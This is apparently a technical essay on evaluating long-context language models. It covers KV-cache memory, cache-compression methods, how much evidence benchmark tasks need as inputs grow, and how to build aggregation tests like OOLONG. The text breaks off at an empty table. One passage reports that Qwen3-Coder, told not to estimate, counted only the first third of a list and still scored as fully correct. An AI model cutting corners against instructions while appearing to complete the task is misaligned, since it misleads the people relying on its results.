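# Evaluating long-context language models when the information a task needs grows with the input

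## How a model stores a long input, and how that memory is reduced

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its context is the text it works from in one call, such as a question, a contract, a long conversation or a whole code repository. Long-context evaluation measures how well a model uses a context of tens of thousands of words or more.

Questions about a long text differ in how much of the text a model needs to answer them. In a retrieval task, such as finding the date a contract expires, the model needs only one clause, however long the contract is. In an aggregation task, such as working out which of two suppliers sent more invoices in a year, it needs every invoice, so the amount of information it must take in grows with the number of invoices.

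The difference matters in practice because a long input takes up a lot of memory, and developers have found many ways to store or read less of it. Most published tests of these methods use retrieval tasks. A method that discards 90% of a contract can still pass these tests if it keeps the right clause. Whether it also works on the invoices depends on what it discards.

### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

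Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The tokenizer in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its freely downloadable models, averaged 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. At that rate, a context length of 128K (131,072) tokens holds about 516,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

The model itself is a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the current token draw on earlier ones. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values *v* under those weights:

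$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of a key. Suppose three stored tokens get scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Deleting the third token changes the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. These still add up to one, so the output doesn't show that a token is missing.

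The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. At each step, it computes a key and a value for only the newest token and appends them to the cache (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management*). This avoids a lot of repeated computation, but the cache grows with every token, and the model reads all of it each time it generates another one.

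The size is easy to calculate. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives it as a product: two (for keys and values), times the number of layers, key-value heads per layer, numbers per head, bytes per number and tokens. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each has 32 query heads, which share 8 key-value heads of size 128. With 2 bytes per number, each token costs

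2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

*KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for personal assistants, arrives at the same figure. The cache takes 8.59 GB at 64K tokens and 17.18 GB at 128K. The model's parameters take about 16 GB at the same precision, so the cache for a full context is larger than the parameters.

### Why developers want a smaller cache

All users of a server share one copy of the model's parameters, but each conversation needs its own cache. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of fast memory. With Llama-3.1-8B's parameters loaded, it has room for three conversations of 128K tokens. Larger models need more cache per token. Singh puts Llama-3-70B at 327,680 bytes per token, so a hundred users with 32K tokens each would need more than a terabyte.

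The cache also limits speed. To write one token at the end of a 128K context, Llama-3.1-8B must read the full 17.18 GB cache. The H100 reads memory at 3.35 TB per second, so this takes about 5 milliseconds, which keeps a single conversation below 200 tokens per second however fast the chip calculates. By Singh's figures, the chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, while attention over a 16-bit cache needs between one and eight operations per byte.

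Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools, add to the memory problem because every tool result joins the context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes computation, storage and data transfer together as the main obstacle to cheaper deployment. Servers also keep old caches to avoid processing the same text twice, and they send caches between machines. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of a 1,000-line source file, which takes up about 1.6 GB of cache in Llama 3.3 70B even at one byte per number.

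### What each family of methods throws away

Token eviction deletes the cache entries of tokens that score low on some measure of importance. Singh describes several rules for choosing which tokens to keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. Some methods choose separately for each head, so a token can be deleted from one head and kept in another. The model cannot recover a deleted entry if a later step needs it.

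Merging keeps some information from every token but stores fewer entries. One type of layer in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, a weighted average whose weights depend on the content. Another type does the same with much larger groups. The model can read the average but cannot separate the tokens that went into it, although both types keep a short window of recent tokens unmerged. Other designs compress old text into a fixed number of summary slots, so each slot has to cover more text as the input grows.

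Quantization keeps every token but stores the numbers in the cache less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts Llama-3.1-8B's cache at 64K tokens from 8.59 GB to about 2.15 GB, plus a little bookkeeping data. Singh notes that keys are harder to round than values because a few of their channels hold unusually large numbers. A method called KIVI therefore rounds keys and values differently. It also keeps a small window of recent tokens at full precision.

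In plain sparse attention, each new token reads only a selected part of the cache, and the next token may read a different part. In DeepSeek's version, a small indexer scores every earlier token with little computation, and full attention runs only on the top scorers. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, gives the example of selecting 2,048 tokens out of 128K, which is under 2%. Other developers select whole blocks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a million tokens of context. At each step, the model loses the contribution of everything outside the selection. The cache stays full size, so sparse attention on its own saves time but not storage. DeepSeek-V4 saves both because it merges entries first and then selects among the merged ones.

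Linear and recurrent attention replace the list of entries with a state of fixed size. Each layer updates its state with every token, so its memory does not grow. Tan, Shen and colleagues point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) that the model can then no longer look up an individual past token in that layer. Developers therefore mix these layers with full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three of them for every full-attention layer, and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has 24 recurrent layers and 4 attention layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Other models combine full attention with layers that store only a sliding window of recent tokens. Google's Gemma 3 models have five such layers for each full-attention layer, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

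Compaction shortens the text itself. When a context is nearly full, the software around the model has it write a summary, drops the earlier text and continues from the summary. The model loses the original wording and any details the summary omits. People can read the summary to see what it contains, which they can't do with a thinned-out cache.

### Finished models and trained-in designs

Eviction and quantization usually change how an already trained model runs. In *KVDiagnosis*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2027) sort 25 methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged into five families, and warn that the same setting can mean different things in different methods. "50%" may mean half the tokens, fewer key channels or lower precision. For Llama-3.1-8B at 64K tokens, keeping half the tokens leaves a 4.29 GB cache, while dropping half the key channels and keeping all the values leaves 6.44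 GB. Stating the memory budget in bytes avoids this confusion.

Developers build recurrent layers and most large-scale sparse attention into the model's design and train the model with them. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the beginning, on sequences of 64K tokens. It also trained the model with a 4-bit cache and let several layers share cached entries. Alibaba added sparse attention to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next later, during continued pretraining on 256K-token sequences, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

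When a method reduces the cache of an already trained model, an evaluator can run the same model with its cache intact (the full-cache baseline) and attribute any drop in score to the method. A model trained with memory savings built in has no such baseline, because the closest full-attention model usually also differs in size, data or training.

Trained-in designs also achieve the largest reductions, as the table shows. The Qwen figures, from *Minima-KV* (2026), exclude a fixed-size recurrent state for each conversation, and the DeepSeek figures exclude a fixed-size window of recent tokens.

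| Model | Main saving in the design | Bytes per token | Cache at 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Query heads share keys and values | 327,680 | 42.9 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Query heads share keys and values | 131,072 | 17.2 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Full attention in 16 of 64 layers | 65,536 | 8.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Merging, 4-bit storage, sharing across layers | 890 | 0.12 GB |

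DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, about seventy times as many as Llama-3.1-8B, but it stores less than a hundredth as much data per input token.

### Prefill, decoding and peak memory

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the cache and adding to it at each step.

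Many eviction methods begin only after prefill because they score tokens by the attention they received from the prompt. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cache Me If You Can* that every cache entry must therefore stay in memory until prefill ends. For example, if Llama-3.1-8B reads 64K tokens and the method keeps a quarter of them, the cache takes up 8.59 GB at the end of prefill and 2.15 GB during decoding. The method makes decoding faster and frees memory for other requests, but it does not let a longer document fit on the same chip.

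Peak memory use can even rise. One codebase in *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) copies the key-value heads before storing them, so that each of the 32 query heads has its own and can evict separately. The uncompressed cache then takes 3.79 GiB, compared with 0.95 GiB in the model's normal layout. Measuring only the cache left after eviction would miss this increase.

To lower peak memory, a method has to compress during prefill. Servers often split long prompts into chunks anyway, and Bhaskar and colleagues evict entries after each chunk. The question often comes at the end of the prompt, so the method compresses early chunks without it. Their patched version therefore attaches the prompt's last tokens to every chunk. *Reducing Peak Memory Usage for Modern Multimodal Large Language Model Pipelines* (2026) applies compression during prefill to images and video. It reports a nearly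 constant peak under a fixed budget, though processing block by block can slow prefill down.

### Compressing before or after the question

With chunked eviction, it matters whether a method uses the question to decide what to keep. Query-aware compression methods do this. SnapKV, for example, scores the document's tokens by the attention they receive from the last part of the prompt, where the question usually is. Query-agnostic compression uses only the document.

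Knowing the question helps a lot when compressing a cache, but it ties the compressed cache to that question. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that SnapKV's accuracy fell sharply when a cache compressed for one question was used for others. Prefilling and compressing again for each question loses most of the time that caching was meant to save. The KVzip method is query-agnostic, meaning it compresses the cache without knowing the question. It has the model repeat the document from its cache and keeps the entries that receive the most attention as it does so, which takes about twice the computation of an ordinary prefill. A company that wants to cache a manual once and answer questions about it all year needs a query-agnostic method, and *EchoPress* (2026) argues the same for conversations and shared prompts.

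The position of the question can determine a test result. A benchmark that puts the question at the end of the prompt gives a query-aware method information it would lack if the document had been cached before the question was asked.

### How common these methods have become

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba listed 59 model releases from 14 families and found enough published detail to classify 58. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention or memory, but 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026 (up to 22 September). They picked the releases by hand and did not weight them by use, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

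They also looked at eleven of the strongest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) in September 2026. Only one, K2-Horizon, used full attention in every layer. Six used sparse attention that selects tokens or blocks by score. Five had recurrent layers, including two that also used this kind of sparse attention. All eleven could still look up individual tokens or small groups of them.

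The main Chinese developers adopted this kind of sparse attention over about a year. The dates below are from Ding, except MiniMax's, which is from Tan and colleagues.

| Developer | First model with score-based sparse attention | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 |
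| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 |

These counts cover only models whose developers publish the architecture. A customer using a closed model through a paid interface may have to infer from its answers whether it reads the whole input at every step.

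## Work out how much information the task needs as the input grows

Before testing a memory-saving method on a task, an evaluator needs to know the size of the task's evidence set, which is the parts of the input a model needs to answer correctly, and how that set grows as the input gets longer. The task's scaling class is constant, linear or quadratic, depending on this growth.

You can usually tell a task's class by imagining an input twice as long. If a contract grows from 200 clauses to 400, the expiry date still sits in one clause, so finding it is a constant task. Counting the clauses that impose a penalty is linear, because the model has to judge twice as many clauses. Checking whether any two clauses contradict each other is quadratic, because 200 clauses form 19,900 pairs and 400 form 79,800.

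For years, the standard test of long-context models was the needle in a haystack, in which a model has to find one planted sentence in a mass of unrelated text. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models and found that nearly all of them handled this test almost perfectly but did much worse on harder tasks as the input grew. In *Is It Really Long Context If All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argued that a long input is a real challenge only when the needed information is both plentiful and hard to find. They called the amount of needed information a task's scope. A scaling class describes how scope changes with input length.

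### How GPT-5 did on tasks of each class

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) apply this idea to five tasks in *Recursive Language Models*. Their paper is mainly about a system in which a model calls itself on pieces of a long input, but they also ran ordinary models on the same tasks for comparison.

The simplest task, RULER's single-needle task, has 50 questions that each need one phrase or number. BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions over a collection of documents, is harder, but the information each question needs still stays constant as the input grows. Each of its 150 questions comes with 1,000 documents, and the answer depends on several of them. One question describes a fish stew and a town festival named after it, and asks who won the beauty pageant in the festival's thirteenth year. The documents for that question run to 8.3 million tokens, but a single article gives the anniversary,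 the year and the winner. Adding documents would make that article harder to find but wouldn't increase the information needed. The code-repository task from LongBench-v2 is similar, since each question depends on a fixed number of files.

The information needed for *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) grows linearly with the input. In the part that Zhang and colleagues used, the input is a long list of general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user ID. The model has to classify each question as one of six types, such as location, number or person, before it can report which type is more common, so the answer depends on nearly every line.

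Zhang and colleagues wrote OOLONG-Pairs as a quadratic task, with 20 questions about the same kind of list. A typical question asks for every pair of users who have each posted at least one question about a number or a location. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the model listed.

| Task | Scaling class | Input length (tokens) | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
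|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Constant (several documents) | 6M–11M | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LongBench-v2 code questions | Constant (several files) | 23K–4.2M | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| OOLONG | Linear | 131K | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Quadratic | 32K | 0.1 | 0.1 |

GPT-5's low scores on the constant tasks come from its input limit of 272K tokens, not from how the tasks' information needs grow. No BrowseComp-Plus input fits within that limit, and neither do some of the code repositories. OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs inputs both fit, but GPT-5 produced almost no correct output on OOLONG-Pairs, the quadratic task, even though its inputs are a quarter as long as OOLONG's.

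Comparing results across input lengths is more informative. Zhang and colleagues ran the needle, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs tasks on inputs from 8K to 1M tokens. GPT-5 did well on the needle task as the input grew, up to its context limit. Its OOLONG scores fell, and its OOLONG-Pairs scores fell at even shorter lengths. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the order of the three tasks matters more than the scores.

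Accuracy can fall as the input grows even when a task is in the constant class. The class describes how much information the answer needs, not how well a model finds it among distractions. In a test on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, which varied the number of documents so that smaller sets would fit in the context window, GPT-5's accuracy dropped as the set grew.

### Why the pairs task requires a list

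OOLONG-Pairs has the model list the pairs because counting them would be much easier. Suppose 131 users meet the condition. The number of pairs is 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515, and a model can get there by judging each user once and doing one multiplication. The same trick works when the two users must meet different conditions. If *a* users meet one condition, *b* meet the other and *m* meet both, the number of pairs is

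$$ab - \frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

With 40, 30 and 10 users, that gives 1,200 − 55 = 1,145 pairs. Counting the pairs takes only three tallies, so the counting version is a linear task. Zhang and colleagues ask for the pairs themselves to rule out this shortcut.

Their fix can make low scores hard to interpret. The case of 131 users comes from one of their runs, on an input of 76,803 characters. Written out with five-digit user IDs, the 8,515 pairs take about 128,000 characters, so the correct answer is longer than the input. A model that wrote four correct pairs and stopped would get an F1 of about 0.1 out of 100, the same as GPT-5's average. You can't tell from a score that low whether the model misread the list or didn't write enough.

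The list doesn't make the reading quadratic either. In that run, the system sorted the questions into types in batches, collected the qualifying users, and built the pairs with a short piece of code. It had to remember only a few facts per user, so the amount to remember grows linearly with the number of users. For someone testing a smaller KV cache, OOLONG-Pairs is a linear memory test with a very long answer. Finding contradictions between clauses is closer to a quadratic task, because short notes on each clause can't replace comparing the clauses with each other.

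### When the question arrives

The scaling class assumes that the model gets the question before the text. If the question comes after the text, the memory has to hold enough information to answer any question that might follow, which may be far more than the answer itself contains.

In one example task, the input has 1,000 items, each with one of six labels, and the question is how often each label occurs. A system that has the question first can keep six running counts of 10 bits each, enough to count to 1,000, for a total of about 60 bits. If the question comes last, it might be about the items from one user or one month, so the system has to keep every label. That takes 1,000 × log₂ 6, or about 2,585 bits, plus the bits for user IDs and dates.

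The same thing happens to a needle test when the haystack consists of other needles, as in the hardest version of one of RULER's tasks. A system that knows the question before it reads the input only has to keep one number, which takes about 23 bits if it has seven digits. Otherwise it has to keep every number, because any of them could be the answer.

| Task | Question first, 1,000 items | Question last, 1,000 items | Question first, 10,000 items | Question last, 10,000 items |
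|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count six labels | 60 bits | 2,585 bits | 84 bits | 25,850 bits |
| Find one number among similar numbers | 23 bits | 23,300 bits | 23 bits | 233,000 bits |

These are minimums for a perfect system that stores nothing else. A language model's cache is far larger, taking up gigabytes for 1,000 OOLONG lines in Llama-3.1-8B, but how these minimums grow with the input still applies to language models. A fixed-size state could hold the counts at almost any length if the question came first, but it would eventually run out of room for the labels.

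Needles usually stand out from the text around them. RULER's standard needle, for example, is a sentence about a "special magic number" in the middle of essays on other subjects. A query-agnostic method can keep that sentence because it is odd, so a good score is weak evidence that the method would keep an ordinary sentence that somebody later asks about.

Both RULER and OOLONG put the question at the end of the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues did this in OOLONG so they could reuse each processed input for 25 questions, which is cheaper. The model still sees instructions at the start that name the possible labels, so it knows what kind of question to expect. Evaluators should copy the order their product will use. If users upload a document and ask about it later, a test with the question first would make the task too easy.

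### How exact the answer has to be

You can answer some questions about a whole list by reading only part of it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 customer comments are complaints and 400 are praise. A random sample of 100 comments will contain a majority of complaints about 98% of the time, so a system could ignore 90% of the input and still nearly always report the right majority.

A sample can't reliably give an exact count. If about 500 of 1,000 comments are complaints, scaling up from a 100-comment sample gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 47. If about 5,000 of 10,000 are complaints, a 10% sample gives a standard deviation of about 150, even though a sample that size identifies a clear majority more reliably.

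The number of items needed to tell which of two labels is more common depends on the margin between them. When two labels cover the whole input and their shares differ by *d*, a random sample of roughly 4/*d*² items picks the larger one about 98% of the time. A 60–40 split has *d* = 0.2 and needs about 100 items, whether the list has 10,000 lines or 10 million. At a fixed margin, the evidence needed in practice therefore stays constant as the list grows, even though an exact count would require reading every line. A 51–49 split needs about 10,000 items from a very long list, or about 900 from a list of 1,000.

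Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder, working through their recursive system, a benchmark task with 3,182 questions and asked which of two question types was more common. The prompt told it not to estimate, but the code it wrote for the final count covered only the first 1,000 lines. The answer was still correct, so exact-match scoring gives it the same score as a correct answer based on all the data, even though it used only about a third.

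OOLONG includes less forgiving questions. For counts, Bertsch and colleagues multiply the score by 0.75 for each unit of error, so a count that is off by 5 gets 0.24 and one that is off by 47 gets almost nothing. Some comparisons also accept the answer "same frequency as", which a sample can rarely establish. Reporting only an average over all question types hides these differences, so it is better to score exact counts separately and record the true margin for each comparison.

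The 98% figure assumes unbiased sampling. A cache method doesn't sample at random, so its accuracy can be lower. If it tends to keep unusual or strongly worded lines, it may keep a larger share of the complaints than of the praise, and even a clear majority of praise could become a minority among the lines kept.

### Whether the evidence grows or only the filler

Many tests let you set the input length, but they differ in what they add to reach it. Hsieh and colleagues lengthen most RULER tasks by adding filler (essays, noise sentences or irrelevant paragraphs). The needles, the chains of variables that a model has to trace, and the passages that answer a question stay fixed.

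RULER also classifies two of its tasks as aggregation. One is to find the ten most common words in a list. As the list grows, those ten words stay the same and the number of uncommon words increases. Deleting the uncommon words wouldn't change the answer, but a system reading the list can't discard a word when it first appears, because the word may come up again later. The memory needed to find the ten words therefore grows with the list.

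The other task, finding the three most frequent coded words, is easier than it looks because word frequencies follow a fixed curve. With the parameter in the paper's example, the three answers make up about 15%, 7% and 4% of the words, and the next most common word makes up about 2.4%. These shares don't change with length, so a random sample of about 1,300 words would usually be enough to tell the third answer from the next most common word, however long the text is.

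The benchmark *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has seven categories of task and lengthens their inputs in several ways. For question answering over Wikipedia, it keeps one or two passages that contain the answer and fills the rest of the input with similar passages that don't. For in-context learning, it adds more labelled examples, most of which repeat what earlier ones showed. For books and legal documents, it cuts the text off at the chosen length.

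Cutting the text to make shorter inputs can make scores misleading. In one of the two summarisation tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 13.6 with 8K tokens of input to 32.9 with 128K, probably because the reference summary covers the whole document and a short version lacks much of the material the summary should contain. The scores then reflect both how much of the evidence the model gets and how much text it has to handle. To measure only the effect of handling more text, an evaluator has to use a reference answer that fits each length.

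The table sorts common tests by what their extra length contains. Zhang and colleagues assigned the classes for the single needle, BrowseComp-Plus, the code questions, OOLONG's synthetic part and OOLONG-Pairs. The other classes follow from how each test is lengthened. In MRCR, a model has to reproduce part of a long conversation, such as the second poem about a given topic. BABILong hides short facts in old novels, and AA-LCR contains questions about business and legal documents.

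| Test | What the extra length contains | What the answer needs | Scaling class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | Unrelated text | One sentence | Constant |
| RULER: several needles, variable tracing, question answering | Noise, decoys or other paragraphs | A fixed number of sentences or passages | Constant |
| RULER: common words | More uncommon words | Ten repeated words | Constant answer, linear memory |
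| RULER: frequent words | More words in the same proportions | A sample of the text | Linear on paper, constant in effect |
| MRCR | More conversation | A few similar texts and their order | Constant |
| BABILong | Novel text | A few short facts | Constant |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Other documents | Several documents | Constant |
| LongBench-v2 code questions | Each repository has its own length | A fixed number of files | Constant |
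| HELMET: synthetic recall, answers from retrieved passages | Decoys or less relevant passages | One or a few passages | Constant |
| HELMET: many-shot learning | More labelled examples | Enough examples to learn the labels | Mostly constant |
| HELMET: re-ranking | More passages to judge | A judgement on each passage, with ten reported | Linear, with some tolerance |
| HELMET: questions about books | More of the same book | Depends on the question | Mixed |
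| HELMET: summaries | More of the same document | Most of the document | Linear |
| OOLONG, synthetic part | More items to label | Nearly every line | Linear |
| OOLONG, game transcripts | More episodes | A few lines up to most of them | Mixed |
| OOLONG-Pairs | More items to label | Nearly every line, and a list of pairs | Quadratic output, linear memory |
| AA-LCR | Nothing: the length is fixed | Several documents | Unknown |

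Most rows are constant, including those for tests that are difficult for other reasons. Bertsch and colleagues checked whether some of the same tests require a model to use the full input. They answered no for MRCR and BABILong, yes for HELMET's summaries, and "in some cases" for HELMET's questions about long documents and for RULER.

The difference also affects results. Yen and colleagues tested 59 models and found that scores on synthetic tasks such as the needle test did not reliably predict performance on more realistic tasks. Most models got perfect needle scores, but openly available models fell well behind closed ones on tasks that required reasoning over the full context, and the gap widened as the input grew.

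The code questions also show a limit of sorting by length after the fact. Their inputs range from 23K to 4.2M tokens, but each length belongs to a different repository with different questions. If accuracy is lower on the longer inputs, the cause could be the length or the difficulty of those repositories.

### What a fixed-length test can show

AA-LCR, a more popular benchmark, illustrates the problem. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, built it from 100 questions about sets of real documents. The sets average about 100,000 tokens, and every answer draws on more than one document. People typically got 40–60% of the questions right on their first attempt. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, got 69%.

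Scores have risen a lot since then. In November 2026, Kimi K3 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* leaderboard with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys, clarified the instructions and used a new grading model, so its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The company has also dropped AA-LCR from its main index.

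The test does show whether a model can answer realistic questions that span several documents in an input of about 100,000 tokens, which is useful to a company whose documents are that long. It can also show whether a memory-saving method lowers accuracy at that length compared with the full-cache baseline.

The benchmark can't show how accuracy changes with length, because the document sets in every category average between 92,000 and 117,000 tokens and the categories cover different subjects. Two models could get the same score even if only one of them would fail at 200,000 tokens.

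It also reports a single accuracy figure for questions that need little evidence and questions that need a lot. Of the 100 questions, 63 concern company documents, with about six documents in each set. Comparing one financial figure across six annual reports may take only six numbers and their labels, which a method that kept a small part of the cache might preserve. Working out the positions of 20 organisations in a government consultation could take much more of the text.

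Small score differences between models also mean little. With 100 questions, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first Moonshot model with score-based sparse attention, scored 2.4 points below Kimi K3. That gap could be chance, and the two models may differ in much more than attention, so it isn't evidence of how sparse attention affects accuracy.

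The 88.7% result doesn't show that long documents are now easy for models. On another fixed-length test, which uses long medical records, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* page reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43.9%. A response passes only if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record, so it can fail for leaving out one relevant finding. Because the two tests differ in subject, questions and grading, we can't tell from their scores how much of the gap comes from needing more of the input.

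Adding unrelated reports to each AA-LCR document set would lengthen the input, but the questions would still depend on the original documents, so this would only measure how well a model performs with more filler. For the information needed to grow linearly with the input, the benchmark would need new questions whose answers change with every report added.

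## Build a test in which most of the input matters

In most existing long-context datasets, the evidence hardly grows with the input. *LongForge* (2026) compares the number of text chunks that hold evidence with the total number of chunks in the document, across seven training datasets. The pooled slope on a log-log scale is 0.15, whereas a slope of 1 would mean that evidence grows in proportion to length. At that slope, a document ten times as long has only about 40% more evidence.

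An evaluator who wants a slope near 1 will usually have to build the test. OOLONG-synth, the synthetic part of OOLONG, is a good one to copy because its method has few steps and works with any collection of labelled texts.

### Choose items that are easy one at a time

One way to build such a test is to use short texts that people have already sorted into categories. Bertsch and colleagues took ten public datasets with 2 to 10 labels each, including spam detection, news topics and app reviews. They picked tasks they could do easily themselves, and reduced finer sentiment and formality ratings to two labels. If a model gets the total wrong on a long list, the cause is therefore unlikely to be that individual items were hard.

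The next step is to remove the items with wrong labels. Bertsch and colleagues ran two fairly weak models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, on each item by itself and dropped the items where neither model's answer matched the label. One was an app review reading "App force closing on changing THEME PLZ FIX!", which its source dataset labelled positive. This removed between 0% and 0.635% of each dataset.

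Even these low error rates add up over a long list. The highest rate came from a set of text messages that average 57 tokens each. About 2,180 of them fit in a 128K context, which would contain about 14 bad items without screening. Nearly all the dropped messages were genuine ones with sexual content that the two models took for spam, so the mistakes would push the spam count in the same direction. A model that made the same mistakes but was otherwise perfect would miss the count by 14 and score 0.02 out of 1 under OOLONG's scoring rule. A 1K context holds only about 17 messages and would usually contain no bad ones. The model would therefore seem to get worse with length because of errors in the data.

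Screening misses a mislabelled item if even one of the two models agrees with its label. An error rate of just 0.1% leaves about three wrong labels in a 3,000-item list, so a random sample of the remaining items is worth checking by hand.

### Fill the context

Bertsch and colleagues measured the average number of tokens per item and took enough items to fill 95% of the target length, after allowing for the instructions. The other 5% is a safety margin, since items vary in length and models split text into tokens differently. If the list overflowed, the software might cut off the last items, and the answer key would include items missing from the model's input.

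Inputs with the same number of tokens can require very different amounts of work. A 128K context holds about 3,190 of OOLONG's general-knowledge questions, which average 39 tokens, but only about 330 of its film reviews, which average 376. Reporting the number of items along with the length helps show this difference.

The builder randomly chooses a mix of labels for each context and draws items to match it. OOLONG prompts state how many items the list contains, so a model that remembered the usual share of spam in a public collection could otherwise estimate the number of spam messages without reading any.

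In a random mix, though, one label is often clearly the most common, which makes some questions too easy. If a builder draws the shares of six labels uniformly at random, the most common label leads the second by about 17 percentage points on average. A random sample of about 90 items would usually be enough to identify the most common label. To make such questions depend on most of the list, the builder has to deliberately set some margins to just a few items.

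Finally, each item gets a random date and user ID, which allow questions about particular people and periods.

### Work from items to a score

OOLONG-synth has three kinds of question. Counting questions are about the labels alone, user questions also involve the IDs, and timeline questions involve the dates. Here is a miniature version with three labels, which the model can't see:

| Date | User | Item | Hidden label |
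|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | 41 | What is the highest waterfall in the United States? | Location |
| 9 January | 17 | How many strings does a cello have? | Number |
| 2 February | 41 | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Person |
| 20 February | 41 | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | Number |
| 5 March | 17 | Which river flows through Cairo? | Location |
| 11 March | 23 | What year did the *Titanic* sink? | Number |
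| 2 April | 41 | How many players are in a cricket team? | Number |
| 19 April | 17 | Who discovered penicillin? | Person |

Because the builder knows the labels, a few lines of code can compute every correct answer. No person or model has to judge the responses, so disagreements between judges can't affect the scores.

Answers that are a label, user, date or comparison have to match exactly. A count scores 0.75 to the power of its error, so closer counts score higher.

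Some questions are easy to guess, so Bertsch and colleagues also calculate the score of a baseline that picks at random among the possible labels, users, dates or comparisons. For counts, the baseline's answer is the number of items divided by the number of labels, which is 8/3 here.

Suppose a compressed cache loses the *Titanic* line and the model gets everything else right:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Score | Random baseline |
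|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many items are number questions? | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Which label is most common? | Number | Number | 1 | 0.33 |
| Which user has the most number questions? | 41 | 41 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Were number questions more common before or after 1 March? | Same frequency | More common before | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average | | | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The same lost line costs nothing on two questions, a quarter of a point on one and the full point on another.

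The baseline score also changes with length. With 3,200 items in the same proportions, the baseline's guess for the count would be off by more than 500 and score zero, so its average would drop to 0.25. A score of 0.4 would be below the baseline on the short list and above it on the long one.

The count formula has a similar side effect because it uses the absolute error. A model whose counts are always 1% too low scores 0.75 when the correct count is 100 but 0.06 when it is 1,000. Recording the percentage error as well shows that the model's relative accuracy hasn't changed.

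OOLONG's question comes after the list, so it can test query-agnostic compression, but only if the evaluator compresses the cache for the list before adding the question.

### Separate the effect of length from the effect of density

Making an OOLONG-synth list longer adds evidence as well as text. If accuracy falls, you can't tell whether the cause was the number of tokens or the number of facts the model had to combine. Adding filler instead keeps the amount of evidence fixed but lowers its density (the share of the input that is evidence), so you still can't isolate the effect of length.

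Real documents tend to dilute evidence too. In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026), evidence made up 6.18% of a collection of 4,755 chunks and 1.09% after the collection grew to 16,294, partly because the larger version had fewer questions. The benchmark in *Beyond Context Length* (2026) has a median context of 103,000 tokens and a median evidence share of 0.66%.

The amount of evidence is the length times the density, so changing one of the three always changes at least one other. The solution is to vary length and density in a grid. This one uses OOLONG's 39-token questions and gives the approximate number of items that count towards the answer:

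| Context length | All items count | A quarter count | A sixteenth count |
|---|---|---|---|
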